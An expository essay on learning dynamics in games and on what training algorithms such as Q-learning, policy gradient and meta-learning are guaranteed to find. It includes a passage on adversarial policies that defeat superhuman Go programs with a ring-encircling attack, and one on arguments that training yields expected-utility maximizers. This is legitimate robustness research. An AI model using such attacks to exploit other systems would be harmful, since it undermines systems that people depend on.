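Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go they crash and get −4 each. Without a traffic light, there are three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each goes with probability 20%, and they sometimes crash and average 0. If they obey a light that shows green to one driver at random and red to the other, each averages 0.5. Neither gains by disobeying it, because a driver who sees green knows the other will wait, and a driver who sees red knows the other will go.

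The light creates a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Imagine a device that draws a combination of moves at random and privately tells each player their own part. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying any instruction while the others obey theirs. Let ψ(j, b) be the probability that the device tells Ann to play j and the others to play b, and let u be Ann's payoff. Then for every move j and every alternative k,

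Σ ψ(j, b)[u(k, b) − u(j, b)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might play, and the same must hold for the other players. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which each player's instruction carries no information about the others'.

Players can reach a correlated equilibrium without any such device, because the history they have all seen coordinates them instead. If we replace ψ with the frequency of each combination in past play, the left side of the formula becomes Ann's average gain from replacing j with k, which is the regret she uses in regret matching. The frequencies therefore approach the set of correlated equilibria exactly when every player's regrets shrink to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that this happens with probability one if every player uses regret matching.

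In Shapley's game, one correlated equilibrium gives equal probability to each of the six combinations that aren't ties. If the device tells Ann to play rock, she knows Ben will play paper or scissors with equal probability. Rock and scissors would each win half the time, and paper would never win, so she can't gain by disobeying. Each player's average payoff is 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium.

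The theorem doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium the frequencies will be near, and the frequencies may keep drifting from one to another. It also assumes that everyone uses the rule. An opponent who knew that Ann was using the rule could keep her regrets above zero. Hart and Mas-Colell give a more complicated version that brings her regrets to zero against any opponent.

Players don't need to know what game they are playing. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell studied players who know only which moves they have and what they have earned so far. Such players can estimate what another move would have earned from the rounds in which they played it. When they rely on these estimates, the frequencies of play still approach correlated equilibria.

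### A weaker kind of regret

Most no-regret learners guarantee only that ordinary regret vanishes, which is easier to achieve. Hart and Mas-Colell describe one such rule, in which a player chooses each move with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, ignoring moves with negative regret.

Suppose Ann is playing matching pennies for $1 a round. So far, she would have earned $3 more by always showing heads and $1 more by always showing tails. These amounts are her regrets, and she shows each side with probability proportional to its regret, so she now shows heads with probability 3/4. If Ben shows heads, heads earns her $1 and tails loses $1, so she earns 50 cents on average. Her regret about heads then rises by 50 cents on average, and her regret about tails falls by $1.50. Weighted by her current regrets, these changes cancel: 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 0. They also cancel if Ben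 shows tails.

We can plot her two regrets as a point on a graph. Because the weighted changes cancel, the point moves on average at a right angle to the line joining it to the origin. By Pythagoras's theorem, its squared distance from the origin grows on average by at most a fixed amount per round. After t rounds, the distance is therefore at most proportional to √t, so her average regret is at most proportional to 1/√t.

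If every player's ordinary regret vanishes, the frequencies of play approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. In these, no player can gain on average by committing to one fixed move instead of agreeing to obey the device before seeing its instruction. This is a much weaker requirement than correlated equilibrium. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated moves.

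Suppose two friends meet at one café on odd days and another on even days. Meeting is worth 1 to each of them, and both always take a detour that costs 0.1, so they earn 0.9 a day. If one of them had gone straight to one café every day instead, she would have met her friend half the time and averaged 0.5. Neither friend therefore has any ordinary regret, even though the direct route to each café strictly dominates the detour. Regret matching would lead them to drop the detours, because it compares each detour with the direct route to the same café.

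Many no-regret rules would also eliminate the detours, but the no-regret guarantee alone doesn't ensure this. The guarantee is enough to make players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the better move in every round.

### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, low ordinary regret brings the players' average behavior close to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann has won an average of 2 cents a round from Ben, and each has an average regret of at most 1 cent. Then no fixed move would have earned Ann more than 3 cents a round against Ben's past moves, and no fixed move by Ben would have kept her winnings below 1 cent a round against hers. If both now chose moves at random according to their past frequencies, neither could gain more than 2 cents a round by changing strategy. This possible gain shrinks to zero as their regrets do.

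The argument works because Ben's regret limits how much Ann could have lost. In other games, his regret may reveal nothing about her payoffs.

Even in zero-sum games, the players' actual behavior may never settle. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies and gradually shift probability toward whichever side is doing better, following the replicator dynamics. If Ann starts by showing heads 80% of the time and Ben 50%, both probabilities will swing between 20% and 80% forever. Each averages 50%, the equilibrium value, over a full cycle, but the two are never at 50% at the same time.

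Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras studied such cycles in 2018 for a broad family of no-regret rules. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) review this and related work in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, noting that averages can converge even when actual play moves steadily away from equilibrium or is chaotic. They also list rules that do settle in zero-sum games, such as *optimistic* rules, which damp the swings by using the last two rounds to anticipate the next one.

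### What uncoupled players cannot do

Regret matching, fictitious play and the replicator dynamics are all *uncoupled*, meaning that each player's adjustments may depend on everyone's actions and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one Nash equilibrium.

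One of the proofs uses a three-player game. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each choose a red or a blue hat. Ann wants a different color from Ben, Ben from Cara, and Cara from Ann. They can't all succeed, and in the only Nash equilibrium each chooses red half the time.

Now suppose Cara enjoys being different about 4% more when her own hat is red. She is then indifferent between the colors only if Ann chooses red 51% of the time, so in the new equilibrium Ann does that and the other two still choose red 50% of the time. If a rule converges to equilibrium in this game, it must keep Ann at 51% once the players reach that equilibrium. But Ann's rule doesn't depend on Cara's payoffs, so it must also keep her at 51% in the original game when the others are at 50%, although the equilibrium there is 50% for everyone.

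Ann therefore doesn't directly correct her own small deviations from equilibrium, and by the same reasoning neither do Ben and Cara. The sum of these direct corrections is zero, and it equals the sum of the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. If every disturbance died out, that sum would be negative, so at least one doesn't die out. This violates Hart and Mas-Colell's requirement that play return to equilibrium after any small disturbance.

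The players fail to converge because they don't know each other's payoffs. They know everyone's strategies and their own payoffs, so they can each tell whether they are playing a best response, but that isn't enough to guide them all to equilibrium. The proof doesn't assume that the players are rational or that they try to improve their payoffs.

Uncoupled rules can converge in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games. In those games, Ann can infer Ben's payoffs from her own because his are the opposite of hers. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, only half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which either the equilibrium or the way players reach it must involve coordination. Uncoupled players can reach correlated equilibrium because it allows their moves to be coordinated, but Nash equilibrium requires them to randomize independently, so the coordination would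 have to come from the learning rule.

### Equilibria that are hard to find

Computation creates another obstacle, which a maze can illustrate. The maze has an astronomical number of rooms connected by one-way doors. Each room has at most one door in and one door out, and an explorer starts in a room with only a door out. Her path can't loop back on itself, because some room would then need an extra door in, so she must eventually reach a dead end. But walking there could take longer than the age of the universe.

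*PPAD* is the class of problems that a computer can quickly translate into finding a dead end in such a maze. These problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general. Finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that this is true even with two players. Most computer scientists doubt a fast method exists, but nobody has proved that none does.

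This makes it unlikely that bounded players quickly reach Nash equilibrium in every game. If they did, a computer could find equilibria quickly by simulating the players. Correlated equilibria are easier to find because the inequalities that define them are linear in the probabilities. This linearity also means that any mixture of two correlated equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. For example, a signal could tell both island drivers to keep left on some days and right on others. If each driver picked a side at random independently, they would sometimes collide.

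### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem applies only to uncoupled rules. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, allow players to use any information, including each other's payoffs. They prove that some games still have no rule that meets three conditions:

- the players' current strategies determine how they move next, continuously and without randomness;
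- players who are at a Nash equilibrium stay there;
- there is a measure of progress, like height on a hillside, that falls continuously along every path outside equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

In the example, two players have three moves each, and the Nash equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that met the conditions would gradually shrink the whole space of strategies onto ever narrower bands around this loop. A continuous rule can't do this, because the space is solid and the loop has a hole in the middle. The rule would have to tear the space, just as you would have to tear a rubber disk to shrink it onto its rim.

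The players could reach an equilibrium from any starting point by picking one in advance, heading straight for it, and stopping early only if they came to another on the way. But some of their paths would begin right beside one equilibrium on the loop and end at the chosen one. Height would have to fall along such a path, although both ends must be at the same height. The rule is also fragile, because tiny errors could push the players off one equilibrium toward the chosen one, then carry them around the loop to where they started.

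The theorem has limited practical importance because equilibria form loops only when payoffs coincide exactly, which almost never happens in a game with arbitrary payoffs. Milionis and colleagues extend it to approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. That version covers a range of games near their example, but it requires players to stay at every approximate equilibrium, even when some could do slightly better by moving.

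Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that in ordinary games the obstacle is computation. Some rules do converge, such as moving straight toward a chosen equilibrium, but the players must first find that equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that if a computer could quickly calculate which way this rule moves from any starting point, it could also quickly find an equilibrium by searching along a line in that direction. This would solve a PPAD-complete problem.

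They conjecture that the same is true of every rule guaranteed to converge in all games. If they are right and such a rule has steps that are quick to compute, then every PPAD problem has a fast solution, even if the players need an astronomical number of steps. This is harder to prove, because a computer can't simulate that many steps. So far they have proved that a rule with quick steps and a quickly computed measure of progress would have consequences that most computer scientists consider unlikely. They also show that one standard method of proof, which uses the rule without examining how it works, probably can't settle the conjecture.

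### Cycles and chaos

Players who don't converge may not cycle regularly either. Play is *chaotic* if tiny differences in the players' starting points grow until nobody can predict their behavior far ahead. Tobias Galla and J. Doyne Farmer reported chaotic play in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013). According to Milionis and colleagues, this and later work show that many learning rules become chaotic across wide classes of games.

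If two players in matching pennies take turns switching to their best reply, they cycle forever. Milionis and colleagues report a 2019 study by Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Farmer, which found that such cycles predict when six different learning rules will fail to converge.

Players can benefit when their play fails to converge, as they did when they cycled under fictitious play in Shapley's game. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) shows that a continuous form of fictitious play always approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so in the long run players do at least as well as they would have done with any fixed move.

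### How players can reach Nash equilibrium

The impossibility theorems don't cover rules that use randomness, and players can reach a Nash equilibrium by searching at random. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that if a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, uncoupled players can find one by experimenting and remembering only the last two rounds.

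For example, each player could repeat their last move if nobody changed moves between the last two rounds and their own move was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Once the players happen to make the equilibrium moves twice in a row, they all keep making them. With any other combination of moves, at least one player keeps choosing at random.

This can take a very long time. If 20 players have two moves each and there is only one such equilibrium, a random round has about a one in a million chance of hitting it, and hitting it twice in a row takes about a trillion rounds. When an equilibrium requires players to randomize, a random search can still come close to it, but Milionis and colleagues note that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the game.

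For some kinds of large games, faster learning may be possible in most cases. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers many-player games with at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. It proves that a simple rule reaches such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of them. But the games that matter in practice may not resemble games drawn at random.

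Equilibria in which players randomize are harder to learn. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, asked which of them players can reach if each repeatedly moves part of the way toward a *smoothed* best response, which favors moves with higher payoffs but never chooses one for certain. Ignoring the effect of smoothing, the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink near these equilibria add up to zero, as in the hat game. So either some disturbances grow while others shrink, or play circles the equilibrium, as it does in matching pennies.

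When play circles in this way, smoothing pulls it slightly inward, and small enough steps keep the players from overshooting. A theorem by So and Ma applies to equilibria near which play tends to circle under every form of smoothing. Players who start close enough to such an equilibrium can get as near to it as they like, and after T rounds their distance from it is at most proportional to 1/√T. If an equilibrium doesn't have this property, some forms of smoothing will never bring the players arbitrarily close to it.

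The equilibria that pass this test are also *collectively rational*, meaning that no small joint change of strategy would make everyone better off. The island drivers show why. If each tosses a coin to choose a side, they are in equilibrium, but both would benefit if both chose left slightly more often. Each would then have a reason to choose left even more often, so they would move away from the equilibrium. In matching pennies, no such joint improvement exists because any change that helps Ann hurts Ben.

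This result is weaker than it sounds, because So and Ma count only the part of a player's payoff that depends on the player's own choice. If two factories pollute each other's air, for instance, the harm each suffers from the other's smoke counts only if its own choices affect that harm. The result also doesn't apply to equilibria in which every player has a single best move, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and players can learn those too.

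### Which equilibrium to expect

The safest general prediction for bounded players is that their long-run frequencies of play will approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, or a correlated equilibrium if they track regret for each move separately. A Nash equilibrium is a reasonable prediction for their average behavior in two-player zero-sum games, and for players who start close to an equilibrium where each has a single best move.

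But a correlated equilibrium can be a vague prediction. At the crossing, a light that gives Ann green 99% of the time is an equilibrium, and so is one that gives each driver green half the time. The prediction also concerns only frequencies, so it doesn't determine what the players will do next.

Some researchers therefore want to describe where learning leads. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes replacing Nash equilibrium with *chain recurrent sets*, made up of states that play can return to with arbitrarily small nudges. These include resting points and cycles, and play converges to them under every continuous, deterministic learning rule. Biggar and colleagues propose assuming that players follow the replicator dynamics, then predicting how likely they are to end up in each stable pattern, given where they might start. These predictions would be more precise but would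 hold only for players who learn in roughly that way.

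## What training algorithms are guaranteed to find

The players above adjust only a few probabilities, but most current AI systems are *neural networks*, programs whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how bad the network's outputs are on the training data. The usual method is *gradient descent*, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

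Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and its loss is (w − 3)². Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 0.6, then to 1.08, and gradually towards 3. Selection among existing networks could favor w = 3 only if some network already had that value. Gradient descent needs only one network, because the slope of the loss at the current w determines which way to move.

For a selection argument, the first question was whether the optimal behavior is among the variants. For gradient descent, we have to ask both whether any setting of the parameters produces the optimal behavior and whether small steps that each reduce the loss lead to that setting. Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper faces the second problem, because it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound.

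Gradient descent is a form of learning because it changes a single system, as when a bakery's owner replaces her oven. But the loss serves as a selection criterion. *Training pressure* is the tendency of a training process to strengthen whatever produced low loss or high reward on the training data. Like competition among Friedman's firms, it favors behavior that works, regardless of why it works.

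### When trial and error becomes replicator dynamics

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives rewards, and nobody shows it the right answer. One simple rule of this kind has an exact link to selection. Suppose a customer chooses between two cafés, and a visit is worth 0.6 to her at the first and 0.5 at the second. After each visit, her probability of choosing the same café again moves toward 1. It covers a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the value of the visit times a step size, s. If she chooses the first café with probability p, that probability rises by 0.6s(1 − p) after a visit there and falls by 0.5sp after a visit to the second. On average it changes by

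p × 0.6s(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.5sp = sp(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.5).

With more options, the average change in the probability of option i is spᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where uᵢ is the option's payoff and ū is her average payoff. Apart from the step size s, this is the equation for replicator dynamics, with her probability of choosing an option replacing that option's share of a population. Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that this kind of learning converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit, where steps become very small and frequent and random variation averages out.

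With larger steps, the customer can settle on the worse café by chance. Suppose s is 1 and she starts with a 50% chance of visiting each café. If she visits the worse one first, her probability of returning there rises to 75%, and after another visit to 87.5%. The chance that she never tries the better café is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × …, or about 29%. Even if s is 0.1, she has roughly a 4% chance of settling on the worse café. Ianni (2011) notes that players who use this rule may fail to learn a Nash equilibrium even when any player who deviated from it would earn less.

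Step size also matters for other rules. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare a biological model, a model of imitation and a standard no-regret rule. All three approach the replicator dynamics as their steps shrink, but with a fixed step size they can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two players and two strategies.

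### Guarantees for small problems

Most reinforcement learning problems involve a series of choices. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it earns 1 and the task ends. If it goes right, it earns nothing at first but enters a room where its next step earns 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 1.8.

*Q-learning* keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state, where a state is a situation the robot can be in. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way toward

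reward + discount factor × highest estimate in the next state.

Suppose all estimates start at zero and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The first trip to the right raises the estimate for the room to 1 but leaves the estimate for "right" at zero, because the room's estimate was still zero when the robot entered. The estimate for "right" rises to 0.45 after the second trip, 0.9 after the third and 1.24 after the fourth, which exceeds the value of going left. But if the robot had gone left first and then always taken the action with the highest estimate, it would never have gone right.

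Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values with probability one. Their theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The learner must also keep trying every action in every state. The proof relies on discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, if every estimate is off by at most 1, the value that each estimate moves toward is off by at most 0.9 on average, so the largest error keeps shrinking.

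Another method, *softmax policy gradient*, scores each action in each state and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^score. It then adjusts the scores in the direction that raises expected reward. Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proved that this method also reaches the best policy in a finite problem, if the learner can calculate the direction exactly and may start in any state.

Reaching the best policy can take extremely long. Consider a single choice between two actions whose payoffs differ by g, and let p be the probability of the better one. Under the replicator dynamics, the log ratio of the two probabilities grows at the rate g. Under softmax policy gradient, it grows at 2p(1 − p)g, which is tiny when p is small, because an action that the learner rarely takes contributes little to its expected reward. The time needed for the better action to reach 50%, when g is 0.1,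 is:

| Starting probability | Replicator dynamics | Softmax policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 5,064 |

These delays compound in longer tasks. An early action may be best only if the learner also makes the right choices later. Until it has learned those choices, training lowers the probability of the early action, which then takes much longer to recover. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems in which the number of training steps is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead the learner has to look. This happens even with exact gradients and a favorable starting point, so a method proven to find the best policy eventually may still not find it in a training run of practical length.

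### What breaks when states share parameters

Go has about 10^170 legal positions, so no computer could store a table with an entry for each. A neural network instead estimates the value of every position from the same set of parameters. This lets it evaluate positions it has never seen, but correcting one estimate also changes others.

Q-learning's estimates can then grow without limit. An example adapted from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has only two states and one parameter, w. The estimated values of the states are w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, and then the task ends. All rewards are zero, so w should be zero.

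Suppose w starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. Updating the first state moves its estimate from 1 toward a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This raises w to 1.08, but it also raises the estimate for the second state, so the target moves further away. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200. Updating the second state reduces w by 40%, which is enough to correct the error if the learner updates both states equally often. If it updates the second state only once for every seven updates of the first, w still grows without bound.

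Policy gradient methods avoid this problem, but with a neural network they may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better. Complete exploration also becomes impossible. A robot can try every action at a fork many times, but no training run can visit more than a tiny fraction of Go positions. In positions it has not visited, the network's behavior depends on how it generalizes, which the theorems for tables do not cover.

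Many neural networks still learn extremely well. But researchers have to judge how close trained networks are to the ideal by comparing the two, which they can do when the ideal is simple enough to calculate.

### Networks that match the Bayesian answer

Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict the weather in millions of imaginary towns. In half of them, 60% of months are wet, and in the other half, 50% are. The network receives a town's weather month by month and outputs a probability that the next month will be wet. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened.

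In about 55.5% of the towns where the first month is wet, the second is wet too. The average loss is lowest when the network's probability equals this frequency, so the best possible network predicts 55.5% after one wet month. The statistician who used Bayes' rule to weigh Mira's belief against Tom's got the same number. The same reasoning applies after any other weather history. Training therefore pushes the network toward Bayesian predictions, with the mix of training tasks as the prior, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network learns about a new town only by keeping track of that town's weather.

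Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because the network learns how to learn. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why it leads to Bayes-optimal behavior, meaning the best possible on average over the training tasks. Ortega, Wang and colleagues assume that the network can represent the ideal strategy, that training finds it, and that later inputs resemble those in training.

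Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the claim on 14 small tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). In ten, the network predicted the next observation in a random series. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, where the best strategy balances learning about both machines against playing the one that seems better. Each task lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent's.

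Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with what an ideal Bayesian agent would need to remember. They could work out what the ideal agent would remember and do from a trained network's memory, but inferring the network's memory and behavior from the ideal agent's memory was less accurate. They suspect this is because the networks keep unnecessary detail. To predict coin flips, for example, the ideal agent needs only the number of heads and tails, while a network may store heads-tails-heads differently from tails-heads-heads. They acknowledge that they chose tasks for which the best strategy can be calculated, and that in harder tasks a network may be unable to represent that strategy, or training may not find it.

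In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues aimed for a much more ambitious ideal, *Solomonoff induction*. This predictor considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. If the shortest program that produces a sequence is N bits long, the predictor makes fewer than N errors before predicting the rest perfectly. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so the researchers trained networks on the output of random programs with limited length and running time. They proved that this training would approach Solomonoff induction as the limits were lifted, under assumptions about the network's capacity and training that they call unrealistic.

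One experiment used sequences with a known optimal predictor, in which the odds of each symbol depended on a varying number of earlier symbols. The largest LSTMs (an older network design) and the largest transformers (the design behind most language models) matched that predictor. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the LSTMs still did well but the transformers did not.

Matching an optimal predictor on simple sequences is weak evidence that a network has learned Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that any good general predictor would exploit statistical regularities, so a low loss does not show that a network weighs programs by their length. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg raises the stronger objection that no computable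 approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction.

Training leads to Bayes-optimal behavior only if the engineer makes the best average result the goal. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to the training procedure that produced agents that were sensitive to risk, or that behaved differently in situations they knew little about. The criterion also matters in evolution, where selection favors caution when individuals share a risk but not when they face it independently.

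### Good on average, bad on rare tasks

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) found that a transformer generally came closer to the Bayesian answer as it trained on more tasks and saw more examples of each. But a network can match the Bayesian answer for its training tasks and still do poorly when the tasks change.

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, trained transformers to work out a hidden numerical rule from examples, a hint about the rule, or both. They measured a hint's value by how many examples would improve the predictions as much. When all hints were about the right rule, in training and in testing, a detailed hint was worth 14.3 examples to the network and 16.1 to an ideal Bayesian. They trained other networks on hints of which 10% were about an unrelated rule. With a hint and no examples, the best policy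 for these networks was to follow the hint at 90% strength, and they learned to follow it at about 88%. They still did so when tested on hints that were always right, because a hint alone gave no sign that hints had become more reliable. As a result, they got only 60% of the value they could have.

Even if the tasks don't change, a network can be nearly perfect on average and terrible at a rare task. Suppose one training sequence in a million comes from a certain task. The network could recognize the task from its opening symbols and then predict the next 1,000 binary digits with certainty. If it guesses them at random instead, it loses 1,000 bits on that sequence. This raises its average loss by only 0.001 bits per sequence, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to improve.

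Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, proved that this is close to the worst that can happen. If a network's average loss is η above the minimum, its extra prediction error averages at most about η over the training tasks. On a single task that makes up a fraction w of training, the extra error can be as large as about η/w, which in the example is 0.001 ÷ 0.000001 = 1,000. If no task is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the average extra error on the test is at most roughly log C + Cη.

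An engineer can therefore protect performance on a rare type of task by giving it a larger share of the training data. But she has to know which types need protection, and an opponent can search for the ones she missed.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) recounts that AlphaGo's only loss came after it responded to an unexpected move with an error. Later programs became much stronger, so it was reasonable to expect such failures to disappear.

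In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it is better than any human. They won by exploiting KataGo's mistakes rather than by playing well. In the main attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounds it, and KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late. The attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

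*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that amateurs easily beat the adversaries that defeat KataGo. KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game would win at least half its games against any opponent if the players took turns to start. KataGo's strategy must therefore be far from equilibrium, although games against ordinary opponents would never reveal this.

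KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and a good player would rarely create the positions that the adversary aims for. KataGo's evaluations were accurate for the positions that came up, much as the forecasts of Kalai and Lehrer's players become accurate only for situations that arise in play. The adversary makes positions that almost never occurred appear in almost every game, which corresponds to a very large C in Li and Teng's bound.

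KataGo's developer then trained it on those positions, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A retrained version from December 2023 lost 65% of its games to a new adversary that used a variant of the ring attack. The developer added positions from that attack too, but the researchers trained another adversary that used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched about 65,000 positions per move. Retraining helped, since the adversaries no longer won nearly every game, but it did not remove the weakness. Another adversary used a different attack, in which KataGo played a stone that let its opponent capture two.

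The case for near-optimal behavior is therefore strongest when a network can represent a good solution, training finds one, and the network later faces each kind of task about as often as it did in training. Even then, its behavior is near-optimal only on average and by the training criterion, so an opponent who chooses the situations can still find some where it fails.

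## Whether training pressure produces expected-utility maximizers

A network can predict the weather well without having preferences. But developers now train AI systems to carry out long tasks, such as repairing software or running parts of a business, and some researchers expect this training to produce expected-utility maximizers, which have consistent preferences as well as accurate beliefs. They argue that a system that doesn't maximize expected utility will waste resources or let others exploit it, and that training should push systems toward maximization because it penalizes waste.

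Suppose an AI manages a delivery company's vans and would pay $1 to swap a red van for a white one, $1 to swap the white one for a blue one, and $1 to swap the blue one for a red one. A dealer can sell it all three swaps, after which the company has its red van back and $3 less. This is called a *money pump*. A money pump can't work on an expected-utility maximizer, which gives each van a number and pays to swap only for a van with a higher number.

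Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving AI systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to act like the rational agents of economic theory. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk, bases the argument on exploitation, which it defines as losing resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values." The AI notices that its preferences are costing it money and repairs them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a version in which selection acts against exploitable inconsistencies, whether or not the AI notices them. If the delivery company's profit determines the reward, systems that keep swapping vans earn less reward, and training selects against them.

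A *selection theorem* is a result about which features of agents a given kind of environment favors. The results on the Kelly rule are examples. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, credits this style of argument to John Wentworth, who set it out in 2021. The aim of Wentworth's program is to work out what selection implies about an agent's goals, its model of the world and how the two fit together.

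John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility. Money-pump arguments show that agents who violate some of these axioms can end up with less than they could have had. Neither result is about selection, so neither shows that training removes agents who violate the axioms. Dominated strategies can survive when payoffs keep changing, and gradient descent can stop far from the best policy.

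### What success at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem based on an agent's success rather than its consistency. The agent pursues a given goal in a world with finitely many states, where it always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. If it achieves enough different goals nearly as reliably as the best possible agent, anyone who knows its choices can reconstruct how its actions change the world.

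Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time. We give the robot two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a red button and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot presses red if k is 50 and green if k is 90. As we raise k, it switches from red to green at around 70, so we can work out the door's probability of opening from the robot's choices alone.

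The theorem bounds the error of such an estimate. If P is the true probability, the estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of stages in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The door goal has 201 stages: pressing the button, then 100 pushes and their 100 results. If the robot's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible, the estimate is off by at most 4.8 percentage points. Even if it is only half the best possible, the error is at most 6.5 points. Long goals therefore require an accurate model even from a mediocre agent.

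Richens and colleagues tested this on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A robot that gets one push and must choose between two doors needs to know only which door is more likely to open, not how likely either is to open. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behavior on such goals reveals nothing definite about the probabilities.

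Nayebi extended the result to agents that sometimes choose at random, need to do well only on average, and can't see everything. His proof also uses bets. Suppose an agent must bet on one of two outcomes, and its average success rate is 5% below the best possible. If the outcomes have probabilities of 75% and 25%, it can bet on the less likely one at most 7.5% of the time. But if the probabilities are 51% and 49%, it could bet on the less likely one every time and still be within 4% of the best. Training for success therefore only forces an agent to learn the differences that matter to its tasks.

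*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) independently extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that are not told which task they face. They have to infer it from experience, so whatever they know about the world must be in their memory.

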